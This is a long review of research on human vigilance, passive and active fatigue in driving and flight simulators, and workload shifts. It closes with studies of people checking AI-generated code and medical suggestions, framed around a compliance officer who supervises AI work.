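Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A c of zero means the officer has no bias for or against reporting, and a positive c means the officer is reluctant to report.

At two o'clock the officer reports 84 percent of frauds and 16 percent of honest payments, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. By four o'clock the officer catches only 69 percent of frauds. Any of three changes could have caused the drop:

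| Officer's state | Frauds reported | Honest payments reported | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two o'clock | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Four o'clock, stricter criterion | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Four o'clock, lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Four o'clock, not looking 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

An employer who counted only the missed frauds could not tell these cases apart. Lapses are especially misleading because the formulas give some loss of sensitivity and some extra caution, even though the officer in the last row judges payments exactly as well as before when looking at them.

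Researchers have argued over the first two explanations since 1963. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers' criterion became stricter during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported that sensitivity fell. By 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, had concluded from dozens of experiments that a stricter criterion was the consistent result. Sensitivity often held steady, and where it fell, the loss was about 20 percent. Raja Parasuraman then reported that sensitivity fell only when items arrived quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in the great majority.

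Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that some of that evidence may be an artefact of how rarely observers raise false alarms. An observer might make no false alarms early or late in the watch, while hits fall from 84 to 69 percent. The formula for d′ does not work with a false-alarm rate of zero, so researchers substitute a small figure such as 1 percent. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.3 to 2.8, even if the observer has only become more cautious, because the false-alarm rate was already zero and could not fall along with the hit rate.

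David Thomson and colleagues tested this idea in 2016 by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, they added a few animals without four legs, which were easy to report by mistake. Sensitivity fell over time when the researchers analysed all the words, but not when they compared the targets only with these lures. In both analyses, people's criterion for reporting a word became stricter. Critics replied that the researchers had ignored much of the older evidence.

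In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used signals of varying strength to estimate lapses separately. They found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. According to the review by Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies using the same approach confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses. Klein and Feltmate still consider it unwarranted to rule out lost sensitivity in every vigilance task. The evidence is firmer that people on a long watch become reluctant to report signals and sometimes stop looking.

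### Why people miss more faults when faults are rare

Observers may grow more reluctant to report signals partly because they learn how rare signals are. In 1978 A. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that observers tend to overestimate the number of signals at first, then cut back their reports until these roughly match the actual number. Practice sessions can encourage the initial overestimate. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018), a quarter of the practice trials used to adjust the task to each student's ability contained a signal, compared with one in 30 during the watch that followed. A student who expected signals at the practice rate would report them too readily at first, and the later correction would look like fading attention.

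The rarity of targets also affects detection, apart from time on watch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the prevalence effect. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun had reported a similar pattern in a vigilance task in 1969. Their observers looked at rows of six discs and reported any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of such rows varied from 2 to 36 percent. When targets were rarer, observers detected a smaller share of them and also made fewer false alarms, as would be expected if they needed stronger evidence before reporting a target.

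Signal detection theory can indicate how strong this effect would be in someone who simply wanted to make as many correct decisions as possible. For such a person the best criterion is:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the prevalence, the share of items that contain a fault. With d′ at 2, as for the officer at two o'clock, this gives:

| Prevalence | Best criterion, c | Share of faults missed |
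|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 16% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.5 | 68% |
| 1 in 200 | 2.6 | 95% |

These figures describe an ideal decision-maker rather than measured behaviour, but they show that overall accuracy can be badly misleading. With one fraud in 200 payments, an officer who follows the rule judges about 99.5 percent of all payments correctly but misses 95 percent of the frauds. Keeping the neutral criterion would catch 84 percent of the frauds but reduce overall accuracy to 84 percent.

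The formula treats a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally harmful. If a missed fraud does 199 times as much harm, the neutral criterion becomes the best one again, but the officer then stops about 32 honest payments in every 200. Customers will complain about those 32 at once, whereas a missed fraud may surface months later or never. An officer who learns from complaints will therefore probably come to require too much evidence before stopping a payment.

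People's expectations about how often signals occur can also persist after the rate changes. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than those who had trained with rare ones, regardless of the signal rate in the test. Planting errors for supervisors to find relies on a similar effect.

### Asking observers how hard they worked

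If observers miss signals because they are working without thinking, they should find the work undemanding. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested this prediction on 64 students, who played quality inspectors in an electronics factory for 50 minutes. Every three seconds a "part", made up of a large green dot with a smaller dot on each side, appeared on the screen for a fifth of a second. Both small dots were 1 centimetre from the large one, except in the one part in 20 that was damaged, where one of them was 1.5 centimetres away.

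Half the students pressed a key whenever they saw a damaged part, as in a standard vigilance task. The other half pressed the key for every good part and did not press it for damaged ones. Ian Robertson and his colleagues had devised this second version to make people respond by rote, so if the mindlessness theory were right, it should have led to lower ratings of workload and stress. Immediately after the watch, 16 students from each group completed the NASA-TLX, and the other 16 in each group completed a stress questionnaire that they had also filled in beforehand.

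Detection fell in both groups, though less in the group that pressed for good parts. Average workload was near the top of the scale and almost identical in the two groups. Stress did not differ significantly between them either, and both reported more distress and less engagement than a large British reference sample. Worries about their own performance rose by 0.8 standard deviations in the standard group and by 0.7 in the other, which suggests that the students were still thinking about the task.

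Other students sorted playing cards by suit and reported much less workload and distress, so the questionnaires could detect that a task was easy. But the sorting lasted only four minutes, and almost any task feels lighter after four minutes than after 50. The experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between the two versions of the watch, because each questionnaire had only 16 students per group.

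Another weakness of the version meant to induce mindlessness is that a student who stopped responding altogether received credit for every damaged part. Students in that group wrongly rejected 15.8 percent of good parts, compared with 3.0 percent in the standard group. Grier and colleagues suggest that the urge to hold back interfered with the urge to press. Simple lapses could also have caused these errors, and would have made detection look better than it was.

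Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed ratings like these alongside comparisons of different tasks and measurements of blood flow in the brain. They concluded that vigilance "requires hard mental work and is stressful". The ratings show that people experience monitoring as work, so an employer who treats the payments screen as a rest from the morning's reports is probably mistaken. But they don't show that the effort causes people to miss signals. People may instead find monitoring exhausting because their minds keep wandering and they have to keep bringing their attention back.

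### Evidence for a wandering mind

Robertson's group supported the mindlessness theory by showing that people who reported frequent absent-mindedness in daily life did worse on the group's task. However, a 1994 study found that absent-minded people did as well as others on a standard vigilance task but rated the work as more mentally demanding. They may have compensated by trying harder.

Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, measured mind wandering during the task instead of afterwards. In a ten-minute online test, 310 students pressed a key for every digit except 3, and the program interrupted them 15 times to ask where their attention had been. From the first third of the test to the last, accuracy fell by 7 percent, and mind wandering rose from about 1.4 to 1.8 on a scale from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely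 off task). Accuracy tended to fall more among students whose mind wandering increased more, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two changes.

The correlation is substantial, but it does not show which change came first. Students who noticed that they were doing badly may have lost interest. Average mind wandering also stayed close to the attentive end of the scale. Students rated their own attention, so the figures depend on how well they noticed it drifting. The test also requires people to interrupt a habit of pressing, which Skinner and Giesbrecht consider a different ability from watching for something rare.

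### Changing the task to separate the theories

Researchers can get closer to the cause of the decline by changing the task and measuring the effect. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports one such experiment, a nine-minute test of 595 students. The students watched for a zero among normal and reversed letter Ds, each flashed for 40 milliseconds. All had a ten-second pause between blocks, but only about half saw a score for the block they had just finished.

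Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without the scores and by only 0.03 with them. Robison and colleagues argue that a score might make people devote more of a resource to the task but cannot replenish it. Both groups had the same rest, so if the decline came from depletion of a resource, it should have been the same in both. This is among the best evidence that the decline depends on how people allocate their attention. A defender of the depletion theory could answer that nine minutes is too short to exhaust anyone. Giving supervisors scores is also harder outside a laboratory, because somebody has to know the right answers first.

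Making the watch harder is another way to separate the theories. If mental resources run out, a task that also burdens memory should exhaust them sooner. Gartenberg and colleagues gave 57 students a 40-minute watch. One group compared two letters on the screen with each other, and the other compared them with a combination they had to remember. The memory group's detection declined more steeply when the researchers counted slow responses as misses, but the two groups declined about equally without that deadline.

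Not every supervisor's job imposes such a deadline. A tired officer who takes two seconds longer still catches the fault if the computer waits for approval, but may be too late if the computer acts unless stopped.

A smaller experiment by Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026), reported in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, also did not show the expected harm to performance from using memory. Thirty volunteers compared the lengths of lines, either with each other or with a remembered standard. Accuracy dropped from 91 percent in the first quarter of the session to 89 percent in later quarters, with no significant difference between the two tasks. The researchers had predicted more false alarms in the memory task, but found more in the other task.

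In *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024) kept the display the same but varied how many duties people had to perform. In the simplest version, people reported when an arrow was out of line. The second version also required them to stop a countdown, and the third added reporting which way the arrow pointed. An earlier experiment with these versions had found that vigilance declined least with two duties, which fits the theory that moderate demand best sustains attention. The new study found a decline in all three versions, and the largest with three duties. However, the data for three duties came from earlier studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to that version.

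Older work on complex displays is just as inconsistent. Harry Jerison had people watch three displays at once, and their detection declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues used between six and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout. "More demand" evidently covers several changes. A second duty in a laboratory task may hold a person's interest or compete for their attention.

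### From laboratory tasks to supervision

These tasks differ from supervision most in how little the observer can do. An observer who sees a part for a fifth of a second cannot look again, open a file or ask a colleague. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. The vigilance decrement therefore fits the officer's afternoon, when payments pass by, better than the morning, when a suspicious report stays on the screen until the officer signs it. In the morning the officer is more likely to fail by not looking for evidence than by missing a brief signal, and clock tests do not measure whether people look for evidence.

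The laboratory signals also have no meaning. An observer knows exactly what a double jump looks like, but an officer must recognise kinds of fraud that nobody has described in advance. Knowing the customers and accounts could make the officer's task easier to sustain. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider found in 1981 that detection held steady once several hundred practice trials had made a task automatic. This suggests expertise can keep attention from declining, but errors in AI output may vary too much for anyone to learn to spot them automatically.

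Many of the volunteers were students earning course credit. Grier's group took away its volunteers' watches and telephones and did not tell them how long the session would last. Signals made up 5 percent of the items in that experiment and a sixth in Robison's, far more than the officer sees. Because people miss more signals when signals are rare (the prevalence effect), detection rates in these tasks may be higher than they would be for people supervising a system that almost never errs.

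Researchers cannot easily make the tasks more realistic without losing precision. They need observers who raise many false alarms to measure sensitivity reliably, and Jerison objected in 1977 that forcing observers to do so might remove what made the task a test of sustained attention.

People other than students also show the decline. The wartime radar observers were trained personnel with lives at stake, though it is impossible to separate fading attention from the other strains of a long flight using reports from patrols. About half of some 30 studies that Swets reviewed in 1977 came from industry rather than the laboratory, and across the experiments in that review, people's criterion became stricter with time. In another study, cited by Robison and colleagues, soldiers who received feedback while practising finding improvised bombs later found more of them than soldiers who had trained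 without it, but their performance still declined during the test.

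## Simulator and road experiments on overload and underload

Researchers can use a driving simulator to make the same road exhausting for one group and almost uneventful for another, then test both groups with the same emergency.

### Wind gusts and a car that drives itself

Saxby, Matthews and colleagues induced both active and passive fatigue with a single design in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (2013). In their first experiment, 108 students drove for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. One group had to correct for frequent gusts of wind, which the researchers expected to cause active fatigue. Another sat in a fully automated car, which they expected to cause passive fatigue. Those students only had to press a switch if one of two red diamonds on the display turned into an arrow to signal an automation failure, which never happened. A control group drove normally.

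The students who drove in wind rated their workload highest on the NASA-TLX, and those in the automated car rated it lowest. Distress rose most in the wind group. Engagement, which combines energy, motivation and concentration, fell in all three groups, but least in the wind group and most in the automated group.

These ratings differ sharply from those of Grier's students, who put their workload near the top of the scale. Both groups had little to do with their hands, but Grier's students had to spot a small difference in a brief flash, while Saxby's participants waited for an obvious arrow. Monitoring may be harder work when the faults are harder to see. The compliance officer's payments screen would be tiring to watch if frauds look almost like honest payments, but only dull if an alert marks them.

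The second experiment, with 168 students, tested whether the two kinds of fatigue affected driving. Saxby and colleagues repeated the 10- and 30-minute drives with more and stronger gusts. They then switched off the wind and the automation, and everyone drove by hand along the same flat, straight road. After two and a half minutes, a parked van pulled out in front of the car.

Students took 1.38 seconds on average to brake after the automated drive, compared with 1.22 seconds after normal driving and 1.16 seconds after driving in wind. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about six metres in the 0.22 seconds between the slowest and fastest groups. The automation group took 1.02 seconds to steer away, compared with 0.65 seconds for the wind group. These averages leave out 11 students who never braked and 22 who never steered, so they may understate the worst lapses.

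Most students hit the van. They avoided it most often after the windy drive and least often after the automated drive, and none of the 28 who had spent half an hour in the automated car avoided it.

This did not show in routine driving. In the two minutes before the van appeared, the automation group held a steadier position in the lane than the wind group. Saxby and colleagues suggest that small, frequent corrections may be a sign that a driver is ready to respond. For an employer, the equivalent would be an officer who handles ordinary payments smoothly but reacts slowly to a critical one.

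### Why only automation slowed the response

Saxby and colleagues considered two explanations familiar from vigilance research. Monitoring might have drained the students' attention, or they might have put less effort into a drive that seemed easy. A harder road should make drained drivers perform worse but lead those making less effort to try harder. In an earlier simulator study, Matthews and Desmond had found that fatigue made people steer worse on straight stretches but not on bends, which favours the second explanation. Saxby's experiment could not distinguish between the two because every student took the final drive on the same easy road.

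However, the students in the automated car reported trying as hard to concentrate on the task as those who drove normally, and avoiding it no more, so they had not simply given up. Saxby and colleagues suggest that each gust of wind reminded drivers what they were supposed to be doing, whereas people in an automated car had to keep the goal in mind without such reminders. Similarly, the officer has to make a decision about every report in the morning but has no decisions to make in the afternoon.

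A simpler explanation is lack of practice. Before the van appeared, students in the automation group had steered for only three minutes of training and two and a half minutes of the final drive. The others had steered for 10 or 30 minutes longer. Saxby and colleagues reported that response time differed between the conditions but not between the short and long drives, as one would expect if practice mattered more than accumulated fatigue. But lack of practice should also have made the automation group worse at staying in lane, and the group was no worse than the others.

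Later experiments by the same group provide better evidence that the problem was too little demand. Matthews, in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, describes one in which drivers typed or spoke replies to text messages before a similar emergency. Replying slowed their response to the emergency after normal driving but sped it up after automated driving. The effect of an extra task thus depended on how busy the driver already was, as expected from Hallsworth's third claim. In another experiment, however, spoken conversation and a trivia game kept drivers more engaged but did not change how fast they responded.

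Active fatigue looks harmless in Saxby's results partly because the windy drive lasted only half an hour, a mild burden compared with checking forty reports in a morning. Saxby and colleagues warn that active fatigue may become more dangerous over longer periods. The test also required only a simple response, braking for a van. Someone who has spent four hours checking reports may still react quickly to an alarm but no longer have the patience to trace a transaction through three accounts.

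### Other comparisons of the two kinds of fatigue

The slower response did not appear in a similar experiment on flying. In *Differentiating Active and Passive Fatigue with the use of Electroencephalography*, Petros, Ferraro and colleagues (2019) had 84 people do a flight simulation task for 62 minutes under active, passive or control conditions. Brain recordings indicated lower engagement in the passive condition than in the active one, but performance did not differ. Over the session, people in general traded speed against accuracy. A supervisor's brain activity can therefore change without measurable harm to the work, at least within an hour.

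In *Comparative Prefrontal Multimodal Physiological Signatures Under Active- and Passive-Fatigue-Inducing Simulated Driving Paradigms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 11 men each do two 80-minute drives in a truck simulator, one on complex roads and one on a monotonous motorway with cruise control. The men rated their fatigue from 1 to 5 every ten minutes, and the researchers used video of their eyelids and yawns to time the changes more precisely. The men reached moderate fatigue after about 25 minutes and severe fatigue after 40 on the monotonous drive, compared with about 34 and 54 minutes on the complex drive.

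The men's brain activity also differed between the two drives. On the complex roads, fast brain waves, which researchers associate with engagement, first became stronger relative to slower ones, then weakened as fatigue became severe. On the motorway, the main change was a late decline. The rise and fall on the complex roads would fit Hockey's account of a person who first tries harder and later lets go, but 11 young men are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers also kept the two drives at least 24 hours apart so that one would not affect the other. This suited their purpose, but it meant they did not measure that effect, which matters to someone who does both kinds of work in one day.

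### How quickly attention falls under automation

Passive fatigue sets in after about 40 minutes, according to *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021). In their simulator, 48 people drove for an hour, either by hand or with automation, and braked whenever a picture appeared, roughly once a minute. Between minutes 30 and 40, people using automation took 1.77 seconds to respond, compared with 1.41 seconds for those driving by hand. The two groups did not differ significantly between minutes 40 and 50, but the gap returned to about its earlier size in the last ten minutes, which makes a fixed threshold doubtful. Participants also pulled over every ten minutes to fill in a questionnaire, which broke up the monotony.

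Attention may fall much sooner. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* (Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher, 2017), 20 people drove six stretches of about five minutes each, some by hand and some with partial automation, while listening for high tones among low ones. About a third of a second after a high tone, the brain produces an electrical response that is larger when a person gives the tone more attention. This response was smaller during the automated stretches, even though the drivers rated them as less demanding and should have had more attention to spare.

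Five minutes is too short to tire anyone. Solís-Marcos and colleagues relate their result to Mark Young and Neville Stanton's theory that attentional capacity temporarily shrinks to fit an undemanding task. On this theory, the officer would be less attentive from the start of the quiet afternoon, and a rest would not help because the officer would not be tired. But the brain response also weakened as the session went on, so fatigue may also have contributed.

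Automation may also redirect drivers' attention instead of reducing it. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, gave 27 volunteers a surprise memory test after ten minutes of manual driving and ten minutes of automated driving. The volunteers had looked at more of the roadside billboards under automation and recognised more of them afterwards. The experiment did not measure whether they would have been slower to notice a hazard.

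In an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, which Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe, drivers had to report vehicles that had stopped in a dangerous position and ignore those that had stopped safely. Performance stayed level in manual driving. Under automation, drivers raised more false alarms as time went on and became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones. This loss of sensitivity differs from the firmest result of laboratory vigilance research, which is that people become more reluctant to report signals over time.

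### Partial automation on real roads

Most of this evidence comes from simulators. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviewed 20 studies of attention during partially automated driving, only two of which took place on real roads. In one of those two, 22 drivers pressed a button whenever they felt a small vibration. They responded more slowly with automation than without it, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. Across the review, drivers tended to respond more slowly to emergencies as an automated drive went on, but their responses did not consistently slow on tasks that required them to pick out one of two sounds. Those tasks may have kept drivers alert by requiring so many responses.

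In a larger road experiment, *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (2021), Lohani, Cooper and colleagues had 71 people drive four commercially available cars on motorways in Utah, with automated steering and speed control either on or off. Heart rate, heart rate variability and response times to a vibration did not differ significantly between the two modes. Lohani and colleagues also compared how well statistical models with and without automation fit the data, and described the result as extreme evidence that automation made no difference.

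That description is too strong. The comparison removed the overall effect of automation together with all of its interactions with age and type of car, so it is a poor test for a small overall effect. In seven of the eight combinations of age group and car, drivers responded more slowly with automation. But the average difference was only about 14 milliseconds, which hardly mattered even if the slowing was real, because a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels less than half a metre in that time.

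The conditions favoured alertness, though. None of the drivers had used partial automation before, each session lasted 20 minutes, a researcher sat in the passenger seat, and the vibration came every three to five seconds. Drivers said that the automation did not bore them. The result shows that supervising a machine does not always reduce attention immediately, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that capacity shrinks within minutes. The experiment did not test drivers who were familiar with the automation and alone in the car.

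Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent 30 commuters cars with Level 2 automation for six to eight weeks and reported the results in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. Coders watched video of the drivers and noted yawns, drooping eyelids and fidgeting, without knowing whether the automation was on. Drivers had to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day each week. On the other days they could choose whether to use it, and they had it on for more than 70 percent of their time on the motorway.

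On days when drivers could choose, they looked more tired with automation than when they drove by hand. However, they tended to switch it off in heavy traffic or bad weather, when they were probably more alert anyway. They looked no more tired with automation than on the random days when they had to do without it. Without those days for comparison, the difference would have looked like passive fatigue. The same selection problem affects any comparison of supervisors who decide for themselves when to rely on a machine.

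Some of the commuters' behaviour did change over the weeks. Warnings from the car, usually for not keeping enough pressure on the steering wheel, became more frequent among the drivers who received them. This is one of the few direct signs of vigilance decay over weeks instead of minutes, though a driver can take both hands off the wheel and still watch the road. Fidgeting also increased, but about as much with automation as without it, so the drivers may have grown used to the cameras.

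Lohani and Cooper worked with many of the same colleagues, so their studies are not fully independent, but the results make it unlikely that partial automation reliably reduces attention on ordinary commutes. The simulator experiments that found the clearest harm used full automation, emptier roads, or emergencies that researchers cannot safely stage on a motorway.

### Neglect among busy operators

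People can also neglect a machine because something else needs their attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed this with a simplified flight simulation in which people steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. The system sometimes failed to report a fault, and people missed more of these failures if their system's reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When people had only to monitor the system, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

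If boredom were the only cause, the result would have been the reverse, since the people with nothing else to do had the duller job. The 2010 review's conclusion that complacency comes from competition for attention is based on this finding. An operator with three tasks can't watch them all at once, and the obvious one to ignore is a system that has worked steadily for twenty minutes. This neglect looks the same as a bored operator's, and an employer who responds by adding work will make it worse.

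Timing may explain the apparent conflict between this result and that of the drivers who responded faster after answering text messages. The messages arrived during the automated drive, before the emergency, so the two did not compete. In the flight simulation, the other tasks continued when the automation failed. If this explanation is right, giving the officer a few reports to review between spells of watching payments might help, but having the officer review them while the payments screen was running would probably do harm.

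Being busy does not prevent performance from declining over time either. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people track a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Performance declined on several measures within about 12 minutes, and the timing of the decline depended on how fast the signals came. Rann and Almor concluded that overload, underload and the effort of staying on task each explained part of the results. A person supervising eight AI agents could show a similar decline.

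### Supervising several drones

Drone operators can have the opposite problem of too little to do, even when they supervise several machines. In a 2013 experiment by Mary Cummings and colleagues, people supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time. But distraction was a poor guide to performance, since four of the five best operators were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best operator switched regularly between the screen and other things, which kept them just attentive enough to step in when needed.

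That strategy works if requests for input wait until the operator looks back. It would work less well for the officer's payments screen, where the money may already have left the bank if a fraud goes unnoticed for five minutes. The number of machines is also a poor measure of demand. An operator whose vehicles rarely need help has very low utilisation, however many there are. By the fan-out formula, that operator could take on more vehicles, but the formula doesn't account for whether the operator is still looking.

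Boredom did not lead operators to rely on automation in every experiment. Matthews describes a two-hour simulation of several drones that researchers deliberately made monotonous. Operators' own reports and eye measurements both showed that they became tired. Automated recommendations helped them with a difficult surveillance task, but they followed the recommendations less over time. Matthews suggests that they may have been shedding tasks. A tired supervisor might therefore stop consulting a useful system rather than approve everything it produces.

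### Moving from busy to quiet work

Experiments that change the level of demand partway through a session most closely resemble the officer's day. Psychologists call the effect of earlier demand on later performance workload history, or hysteresis. McKendrick and Harwood (2019) summarise several decades of this research in *Cognitive Workload and Workload Transitions Elicit Curvilinear Hemodynamics During Spatial Working Memory*. In one early experiment, the pace of a task increased step by step, and performance suffered when the pace later decreased. In another, people detected fewer signals after a sudden increase in pace. In most of the studies, a change in either direction did some harm, and in at least one, a decrease did more harm than an increase.

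*MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of research with a set of simplified cockpit tasks, describes an experiment that tested the decrease more directly. People steered a target and monitored a system, and the work changed from hard to easy during the session. After the change, they did significantly worse on both tasks than people whose work had been easy throughout. One measure of brain activity adjusted quickly to the easier work, but another adjusted slowly. The researchers concluded that people may be slow to adapt when demand suddenly drops.

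People's ratings of workload and stress did not reflect the change. After a hard morning, someone might therefore perform below their usual level in the afternoon but report that everything is fine, so an end-of-day questionnaire would miss the effect.

The evidence for an effect of workload history is narrower than it first appears. *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking* notes that researchers most often observe the effect when demand falls, as in the officer's case. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* calls the harm from changes in workload consistent and robust, but it cites the same nine studies as McKendrick and Harwood, and Cox-Fuenzalida is the lead author of four of them. The cockpit review describes earlier findings on which kinds of change matter as rather mixed.

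Saxby's second experiment also provides evidence on drops in demand, although Saxby and colleagues did not design it for this purpose. The students who had driven in the wind moved abruptly to a calm, straight road, and they were the fastest group to brake for the van. They should have been slow if a drop in demand impairs attention. The slowest group was the students from the automated car, who had gone from almost no demand to driving by hand.

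The two results may be compatible. A driver who has been correcting for gusts still has both hands on the wheel and is ready for a sudden event, but might do worse at a task that requires patient checking. Stronger or longer demand might also exhaust the driver and reduce this readiness. Both possibilities are guesses until someone varies the length of the demanding period and tests drivers on both kinds of task afterwards.

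In these experiments, demand changed within minutes, usually without a pause, so the results mainly apply to the officer's first few minutes at the payments screen. By four o'clock, the officer has had lunch and then two hours to adapt. In Mackworth's clock test, a half-hour break fully restored detection. If lunch has the same effect, the morning's reports would not contribute to the officer's lapse at four o'clock. To find out, researchers would have to compare officers who spent the morning checking reports with officers who spent it on light work, and give both groups the same afternoon work.

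## Experiments with people who check AI output

The compliance officer spends the morning deciding whether pages of text or code are correct, which nobody in the simulator experiments had to do. Researchers who study this kind of checking often recruit programmers, because the researchers can find out whether a program is wrong by running it. Many of the other experiments use doctors.

### What checking costs

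AI saves time only if using and checking it takes less time than its usable output would have taken by hand. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, and prompting the AI and checking its answer takes r minutes. If the checker accepts a share a of the answers and redoes the rest by hand, the average time per task is:

time with AI = r + (1 − a) × T

The AI saves time only if r, the time spent prompting it and checking its report, is less than a × T, where a is the share of its reports that are usable and T is the time the officer needs to write one without it. If the officer needs 30 minutes to write a report and can use 44 percent of the AI's reports, prompting and checking must take less than about 13 minutes. If 95 percent are usable, the limit is about 28 minutes.

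*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research organisation METR in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, and the developers accepted slightly less than 44 percent of what their AI tools produced. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

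Checking accounts for only part of the extra time. In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers with AI spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, this review and cleanup takes about 11 minutes. Developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, were idle slightly more, and spent less time writing code. The share of time spent checking varies between settings. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers spent 22 percent of their time verifying suggestions.

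The slowdown probably no longer applies to current tools. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now needed 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers 4 percent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept tasks out of the experiment for that reason, so the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers also ran several agents at once while working on something else, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

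As AI improves, people can use more of its answers, so they save time overall even if each check takes as long as before. A speedup therefore doesn't show that checking has become easier. People may also spend the time they save on more checking. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers with AI finished the earlier stages of a task sooner and had more time left for verification. Of the 16 who let the AI write the code, 11 spent the verification stage examining it by hand.

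Using a language model saved doctors little time in a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with or without the model. Those with it took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, a difference that could be due to chance.

Time is also a poor measure of strain. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had 20 computer science students read short Java programs, with or without help from a chatbot, and press a button whenever they felt a vibration. Slower responses on this kind of test, which Lohani and colleagues used in cars, indicate that a person has less attention to spare. The students responded 11 percent more slowly with the chatbot than without it, but rated their workload the same. They were still 7 percent slower during the quiz that followed,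 when they could no longer use the chatbot.

Half of these students rarely or never used language models, so some of the effort may have come from unfamiliarity. The experiment also did not compare checking work with doing it, because the students had the same code to read in both conditions and the chatbot gave them more to read.

Burelli and colleagues did compare programming with and without AI, and their recordings suggest the opposite effect. With AI, people's brain waves suggested lower engagement during the first task, and they blinked more during the second, which the researchers also took as a sign of lower engagement. This evidence is weak because each signal appeared in only one of the two tasks. The result is compatible with the earlier one if checking code takes less effort than writing it and reading code with an AI's comments takes more effort than reading it without them.

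*When Help Hurts*, by Guangrui Fan and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether verification load causes exhaustion. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, 60 people completed three Python tasks using either no AI or one of three interfaces to the same model. With AI, they worked faster, made fewer mistakes and reported a lower workload. But their stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and an index of verification load partly explained the increase.

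The index combined failed runs, time before the first compile, rewritten code, switches between windows or activities, and pauses. Tired programmers pause more and make more failed attempts, so the index may partly measure fatigue. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to randomly vary the amount of checking.

### What checkers miss

Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

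Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers on checking assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a function's result. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an assertion. Half of the assertions were wrong.

In the experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers used a coding agent for six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic test in two others. In the remaining two it contained a silent fault, which the test did not catch. For instance, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

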